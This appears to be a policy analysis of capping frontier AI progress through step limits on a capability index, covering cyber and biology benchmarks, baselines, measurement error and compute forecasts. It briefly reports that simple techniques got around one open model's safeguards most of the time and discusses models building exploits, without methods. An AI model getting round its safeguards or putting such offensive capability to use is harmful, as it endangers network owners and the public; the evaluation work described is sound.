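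Kimi K3 seems to be an exception. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it a score of 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When the US and UK governments had it attack a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average. NIST reports that the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5. Those models may also have been stronger overall, which would explain part of the difference.

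All these correlations come from a period with no limit on the general index, when companies had reason to improve every skill that customers would pay for. Under a legal limit, general capability may predict hacking less well. A company that had used up its permitted step could keep training its model on one valuable skill, and if that skill was finding flaws in software, the model would also get better at hacking. Epoch AI's cyber data already include a score for one specialized model, a cyber version of GPT-5.5.

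### From test scores to possible harm

A large gain in a dangerous skill may do little harm and a small gain a lot, because some harms begin only when a model can complete the whole task. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 stages on the way to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never reached the last stage in 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable comparison models reached it in 20 of the 41 on average. A model can therefore score eight points higher on this test without bringing an attacker any closer to a finished exploit.

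Tests that count only complete attacks show the opposite pattern. On CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A few months later Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Gradual progress can produce such a jump. If an attack has ten independent stages, raising a model's success rate at each stage from 70% to 90% raises its success rate for the whole attack from 3% to 35%.

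Who has access to a model can matter more than the size of the step in capability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and anyone could download it. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

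GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, so a limit on frontier steps would not have applied to it. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, it turned published security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000, as Stewart reports, and the model needed no human input. The same approach failed against Chrome.

Real-world figures can also mislead. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations recorded in their software rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search for vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor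 vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

In biology, tests are even further removed from actual harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of practical laboratory questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. In a trial that the research organization Active Site published in 2026, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The models dated from mid-2025, and so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. But a regulator who relied on the benchmark alone would have expected a much larger effect.

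### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

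Nobody outside the companies can tell how large a step these models took in cryptanalysis (code-breaking), or whether any index would have shown it. The tests in the June version of the Cyber ECI mostly concern software flaws, and none requires a model to find a new mathematical weakness in a standard algorithm.

Anthropic had released a dedicated test, CryptanalysisBench, earlier in 2026. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes two results released with it. One was a structural weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that experts had studied for two years. Finding it cost about $100,000 in computing. The other result made attacks on a weakened version of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster. Neither threatened a system in use, but they were a warning that a more capable model might go further. If the companies ran CryptanalysisBench on the models behind the December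 findings, they have not published the scores.

Even a good cryptanalysis benchmark might still have given little warning. Its makers can include weaknesses that experts already know, but these are easier to find than new ones. They can also include problems that nobody has solved, but every model scores 0% on those until one succeeds. A score also measures what a model can usually do, whereas an attacker needs to find a particular weakness only once and can then use it without the model.

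For the same reason, a limit that applied only at release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm. These models were unreleased, and the discovery would remain dangerous even if the companies deleted the models. A step limit could help only if it covered models before their developers used them internally.

### Separate limits for dangerous domains

The most direct remedy is a separate limit for each dangerous domain. A regulator could allow a gain of ten points on a mathematics index but only three on a hacking index. Separate limits would also let a developer comply without slowing progress in every domain, for example by removing training data, as Moonshot did. Moonshot's removal, however, left most of the gain in place.

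Domain limits would be much noisier than a general one. The interval for Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber ECI is ten months wide, and the US and UK governments' overall estimate for Kimi K3 had unusually wide error bars because it relied on ExploitBench alone. The normal pace of progress is also uncertain. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A limit of one year's normal progress would allow tasks to become 2.8 times as long under the first estimate and 5.9 times as long under the second.

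More data would help, but good tests of dangerous skills are scarce, and many have to stay secret. A public set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone do it. Moonshot's exploit test, OpenAI's cyber ranges and several of AISI's are private, so a regulator would need its own tests or access to theirs.

Under another rule, the regulator would measure every domain and count only the largest gain. This would prevent a company from using weak results in other domains to hide a large gain in one, but the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose a model has truly gained three points in each of six domains, and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points. The largest measured gain would average about 5.5 points, and the model would appear to exceed a five-point limit 65% of the time. The regulator could require strong evidence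 that a domain gain exceeds the limit, but then it would miss some gains that really do.

A rule that set the same point limit for every domain would also depend heavily on the scale. Epoch AI scales its indices so that five points on the math index and five on the cyber index correspond to similar general progress, but the two gains may not add similar danger.

An index with several dimensions would show strengths and weaknesses separately without requiring anyone to choose the domains in advance. But statistical methods find the directions in which models differ, and these need not correspond to the dangers that concern a regulator, as Epoch AI's second component, "Claudiness", illustrates. More flexible structures can also predict worse. Hardy and colleagues found that a structure with six correlated abilities ranked held-back correct answers above incorrect ones 73% of the time, compared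 with 90% for a single general ability. Six separate abilities managed 95%, which gives some support for measuring each domain separately.

### Absolute danger thresholds

Many companies' safety policies set absolute thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic training build a biological weapon. A model that may have reached one needs stronger safeguards, even if it is only slightly more capable than the last model. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached such a threshold, so it released the model under stricter protections.

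A threshold, like any ceiling, does not need an interval scale. It also guards against a series of small steps that a step limit would permit but that add up to a dangerous model. And it can be defined directly in terms of harm, such as whether a model can complete an attack on a well-defended network.

Choosing the threshold is hard. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, points out that security conditions keep changing as people discover new vulnerabilities and repair old ones. An ability that counts as advanced today may later be a routine part of defense, and attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. A hacking threshold would therefore need regular revision. The companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds, often using a mix of tests, trials and expert opinion that outsiders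 can't repeat.

With only a threshold in place, a developer whose last model was safely below it could train one far above it, and would learn this only by testing the finished model. On CyScenarioBench, scores of 0% in 2025 didn't show how close the next models were to completing an attack. A domain step limit would make such an overshoot less likely, as long as its tests gave partial credit for completing the earlier stages of an attack.

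## Turning an index into a limit

A law that only said a new model may score at most five ECI points above an earlier one would be unenforceable. It would also have to specify which earlier model counts, how much measurement error to tolerate, which version of the index applies, how soon a developer may take another step, and whether the limit covers training, internal use or only release.

The table shows how much these choices matter for the 13 models that set a record between September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and June 2026. All the values come from a single fit that Epoch AI made with data from September 1, 2026, so they are on the same scale. One column gives each model's step from the best public model of the time, and the other gives its step from the developer's own best earlier model.

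| Model | Release | ECI | Step over previous record | Step over developer's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 7.59 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 8.44 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 4.39 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
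| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 7.22 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 4.78 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 4.75 |

A five-point limit measured from the previous record would have stopped only o1-mini and o1, the models that introduced reasoning. It would also have stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro if it were measured from the developer's own previous best model.

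### Five points above which model?

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. Stewart reports that the previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so Fable 5.2 exceeded the public frontier by 5 points, exactly the permitted step. But it was 13 points above Claude Fable 5, which scored 161 when it came out in June.

Anthropic had other models in between. Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which would make the step ten points. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 5.5 a 28% chance of being more capable than Astra, so the two must have been close. Measured from Opus 5.5, the step was perhaps six points.

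A limit should compare a new model with the developer's most capable earlier model. A law that referred to the developer's "last model" could produce absurd results. In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 143.56, twelve days after GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July and scored 161.06. That is 17.5 points above GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's last model at the time, but slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, its most capable.

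Using the public frontier as the baseline makes it easier for companies to catch up. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points above Meta's best earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, but six points below the frontier of April 2026. Under a limit measured from its own models, Meta would have needed four steps to reach Muse Spark's score, although stronger models were already on the market.

With a public baseline, every release by a competitor raises a company's allowance. The order of release also matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the top of the ECI. If they are about equally capable, the company that released first used a whole permitted step and the other used none.

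A regulator could instead measure from the last approved model, meaning the most capable one that has already passed the test. Suppose this rule had taken effect just after o1-mini appeared, with o1-mini as the first approved model. o1 would have failed in December 2024 because it was 6.03 points above o1-mini. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would have passed in January 2025, at 3.08 points above o1-mini. OpenAI could then have resubmitted o1, which was only 2.95 points above R1. The limit would have delayed o1 by 34 days, and every later record in the table would have passed.

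If only OpenAI's own approved models had counted, o3-mini would have been the intermediate model and the delay would have been 45 days. This exercise assumes that companies would have built the same models on the same dates, which is doubtful. But it shows how an intermediate model can make a stronger one permissible. A company could create one on purpose by first releasing a weakened version of the model it wants to sell. An approved model should therefore become a baseline only after people have used it for some minimum time, perhaps several months.

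A model should count as new, and have to pass the test, from the day its developer first uses it internally, because some of the dangers begin then. But it should not count as a baseline for later models until it has been approved and people outside the developer have used it. Otherwise a developer could take four five-point steps in private and then release a model 20 points above anything the public has seen.

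Scores for unreleased models also have to be on the public scale, so AECI values can't be used. Testers would have to run the public index's benchmarks on those models.

The best baseline for most purposes is probably the developer's own most capable approved model, since the case for small steps depends on familiarity with a model's faults. A company far behind could get an exemption as long as its new model stays below the public frontier. The model would still need thorough testing, because it could have new faults even at a level of capability that other models have already reached.

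### Who bears the doubt

When Fable 5 came out, its 90% interval ran from 156 to 169. An interval that wide corresponds to a standard error of about four points. The standard error of a gain depends on the standard errors of both scores, s₁ and s₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

standard error of the gain = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

If two scores are each as uncertain as Fable 5's was at release, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 5.6 points. A measured gain of 5 points would then have a 90% interval from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 14.

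The uncertainty falls as test results come in. By September, Fable 5's interval had narrowed to between 159.3 and 165.8. The gain between two independent scores with intervals that wide has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

Errors shared by both models' scores mostly cancel out of the gain between them. Epoch AI measures every model's position relative to two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the true distance between the anchors were 10% smaller than the fitted distance, Fable 5.2 would rise from 174 to about 177 and GPT-6 Astra from 169 to about 171, but the step between them would grow only from 5 to 5.6 points.

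Analysts can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating the gain in each draw from the Bayesian fit. Stewart gives an example of the result, a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. If the gap between them was about five points, its standard error was only about two. For the same gap, two independent scores as uncertain as Fable 5's in September would have given a probability of 96%, and two as uncertain as Fable 5's at release, 81%.

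The law must also specify what happens when the interval for a gain includes the five-point limit. It could ignore the interval and use the best estimate. It could require the upper bound to be below five points, so that the developer has to show that the step is small enough. Or it could stop a model only if the lower bound is above five points, so that the regulator has to show that the step is too large. The next table gives the largest measured gain that would pass under each of the last two rules, using 90% intervals.

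| Quality of the two scores | Standard error of the gain | Largest gain that passes if the developer must prove compliance | Largest gain that passes if the regulator must prove a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at release, independent errors | 5.6 | −4.2 | 14.2 |
| Fable 5 in September, independent errors | 2.8 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Fable 5 in September, correlation of 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

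With scores as uncertain as Fable 5's at release, a developer who had to prove compliance would need a new model that scored four points below the old one. If the regulator had to prove a violation instead, a 14-point step, equal to a year of progress at the recent pace, would pass.

The burden of proof would also have changed how many steps a five-point limit stopped over the past two years. Of the 13 steps over the previous record, two exceed five points on the best estimate. If the regulator had to prove a breach, the limit would have stopped none. If developers had to prove compliance, it would have stopped eight if the errors were independent, four of them by less than a quarter of a point, but only three (o1-mini, o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro) if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. A rule that uses bounds therefore needs the correlation between errors as well as each model's published interval.

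Suppose the standard error of a gain is two points. A rule based on the best estimate would stop a model with a true gain of four points about 30% of the time, and let through one with a true gain of seven points about 15% of the time. If the developer had to prove compliance, the rule would stop the four-point model 87% of the time. If the regulator had to prove a violation, the rule would let the seven-point model through 73% of the time.

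The burden of proof also affects how much testing companies want. A developer who must prove compliance benefits from more tests, because they narrow the interval, while one who passes unless the regulator can prove a violation benefits from as few as possible. So it seems better to put the burden on developers and make the limit generous enough to allow for the error. For example, if the intended maximum is five points and the standard error is two, the law could require the upper bound to be below eight.

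The regulator could also set a maximum probability that the true gain exceeds five points. A maximum of 50% is close to using the best estimate, and a maximum of 5% puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a model's probability fell between those two figures, the regulator could approve it for a limited group of users while testers collected more scores.

### Refits and frozen versions

A model's index score can change after release even if the model doesn't. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. By November, Astra's score had risen to 169. The switch to the Bayesian method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so either it affected Astra unusually strongly or new test results account for part of the change.

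At 166, Astra was four points above GPT-5.6 Sol and within the limit. If Sol's value had stayed the same, Astra would have been seven points above it by November, and OpenAI would have been selling a model that violated the limit. A model over the limit can also come within it if the baseline model's value rises.

Mixing values from different fits causes the same confusion. Fable 5.2 was five points above Astra's November value but eight above Astra's first value. The 13-point step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 also mixes fits, because it compares Fable 5.2's November value with Fable 5's June value. With Fable 5's September value, the step is 11.5 points.

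Even a trivial change can alter whether a model exceeds the limit. In the September fit, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.97 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 154.98, a step of 5.01 points, so Opus 4.6 would have exceeded the 5-point limit by 0.01 points.

Epoch AI's Bayesian fit estimates each value from random draws and requires the equivalent of at least 400 independent ones. If a model's capability has a standard deviation of two points, the average of 400 draws has a standard error of 0.1 points. Rerunning the program on the same data with different random numbers could therefore change the outcome of a case like that of Opus 4.6, so the law would need a rounding rule.

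The remedy is to freeze a version of the index and use it for every verdict during a fixed period. A frozen version has to specify:

- the benchmarks, including the exact questions, graders and conditions of elicitation
- the difficulty, slope and noise level fitted for each benchmark
- the exact versions of the anchor models (the September fit uses the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)
- the treatment of extreme scores, which Epoch AI now clips to between 0.1% and 99.9%
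- the remaining statistical assumptions, the software and the random seed.

Once the benchmark values are fixed, testers can calculate a new model's capability from its own scores. Other companies' results can't change it, and anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. An appeal would then be about whether the testers ran the benchmarks properly.

Freezing also preserves mistakes. If the fit overestimated the difficulty of a new benchmark, every model that does well on it will look too capable until the next version. The tests will also saturate, so a frozen version needs an expiry date, probably within a year, or sooner if the tests are no longer hard for the leading models.

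When a new version takes effect, the regulator would recalculate the values of all approved models and measure future steps on the new scale. Withdrawing approval because of a refit would be unfair to a company that had followed the rules and disrupt its customers. The regulator could instead subtract the excess from the company's next step. If a refit showed that OpenAI had taken a step of seven points instead of four, its next permitted step would be three points.

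### Many small steps

In the year to June 9, 2026, nine models set new records. Together they raised the frontier by 15.4 points, but the largest step was 3.2 points. A limit of five points above the previous record would have allowed all nine.

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about 130 days to rise five points. Since September 2024, there has been a new record holder every 53 days on average. If each had raised the record by the full five points permitted, the frontier would have risen by about 34 points a year, more than twice the actual pace.

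A limit per model also favors companies that release often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points above the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out 166 days earlier. OpenAI gained 7.6 points in 184 days, from o3-pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, but spread the gain over three record-setting releases. The two companies improved at a similar pace, yet a limit based on each developer's own best model would have blocked Gemini 3 Pro and allowed all three OpenAI releases.

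A minimum interval between steps would remove this advantage. A limit of five points every 130 days would hold a developer to the recent pace, and five points every 261 days would hold it to half that pace. But a strict interval would delay small updates, including ones that fix safety problems. The regulator could exempt updates that gain less than one point, provided it measured them all from the same baseline so that they could not add up to a large step.

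A yearly budget is more flexible. A developer with seven points a year could use them on one large upgrade and several small ones, subject to the five-point limit on each. The budget should cover any twelve-month period, not the calendar year. Otherwise a developer could use one year's seven points in December and the next year's in January.

The simplest way to apply such a budget is to compare each new model with the best model approved at least a year earlier. By this measure, the public frontier rose about 24 points in the year to November 9, 2026, from roughly 150 (GPT-5 Pro) to 174 (Fable 5.2). That is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and far above the trend of 14 points a year.

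Fable 5.2's score doesn't prove that the trend has changed. Epoch AI's September fit put the frontier at about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record model. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that interval. The fit used the older statistical method, which could account for a point or so of the difference. Stewart describes the score as just one data point.

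A regulator might want to tighten the limit automatically if the pace of progress doubled. Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could detect such a change. They simulated a decade of models whose capability improved at a steady rate and then at a faster one, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They fitted the index to those scores and checked whether the frontier's slope had risen by more than a set ratio.

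When noise was moderate and all the models sped up, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

The method's false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a regulator ran 100 such checks, and the pace had doubled in ten of them. Even if the method caught all ten, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real.

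Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A flag should not tighten the law by itself. A budget in points doesn't need these flags, because it allows the same gain each year, however fast companies can improve their models.

### Predicting a gain before training

A company can't know a model's ECI value until the model exists. A limit on the index therefore restricts what the company may do with a model after training, but can't by itself stop the company from building it. A model over the limit would remain on the company's computers, where somebody could steal it or use it in secret. The company would also have spent a great deal of money on the model and would press for an exception.

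If developers could predict gains reliably, the law could apply before training. One way to predict them is from computing power. Ho and colleagues describe capability with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the amount of training compute, k is the gain from increasing it, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they used families of models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. Enough data existed for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), and the average k was 0.168.

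With the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the anchor, five ECI points equal 0.21 of the paper's capability units. If the methods stay the same, a developer needs exp(0.21 / k) times as much compute to gain five points.

| Source of the estimate | k | Compute needed for five ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 2.9 times |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 3.2 times |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 3.5 times |
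| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 5.8 times |

Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 estimate least, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. The true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, because every estimate comes from older models by one company. Much of current models' ability comes from reinforcement learning, and compute used for it may not have the same effect.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would raise the frontier by about 0.3 units a year, or seven ECI points, even if training compute stayed the same. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or roughly 2 to 12 points. At the central estimate, a developer would gain five points in eight and a half months without using more compute. Across the range, that gain would take between five months and two years.

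A law that translated the five-point limit into a 3.5-fold increase in compute would therefore be too lenient. If a developer trained a new model six months after the baseline, better methods would account for about 3.5 of the five points, leaving 1.5 points, which would allow only about 1.4 times as much compute. After nine months, the limit would allow no increase in compute.

These are averages, and individual models can be far from them. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth of its training compute, according to Ho and colleagues. If their training methods had been equally good, GPT-5 should have scored about six points lower than Grok 4. It scored three points higher in the September fit. A regulator relying on compute alone would have misjudged the gap between the two models by more than nine points, nearly twice the permitted step.

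Epoch AI's prediction interval for the next record model, based only on the date, was almost ten points wide by November. A developer knows its own methods and would usually make a better forecast, but the forecast would have to be accurate to within a point or two to determine whether a planned model will stay within a five-point limit.

A more practical rule would ask developers to file a forecast before training and to test the model at agreed stages. If an intermediate version had used most of the permitted step, the developer would have to stop or get permission to continue. The regulator could also compare past forecasts with results and require more frequent testing from companies whose models often turned out stronger than predicted.

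A developer whose finished model exceeded the limit might still be able to release a weaker version. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, which scored 158.67 and 161.71. Under a tighter limit, it could have sold the ordinary version and held back Pro. But if Pro's advantage comes mainly from using more computing time per answer, customers could recover some of it by running the ordinary version many times and choosing the best result. So testers would have to measure the weaker version with that extra computing time before approving it.
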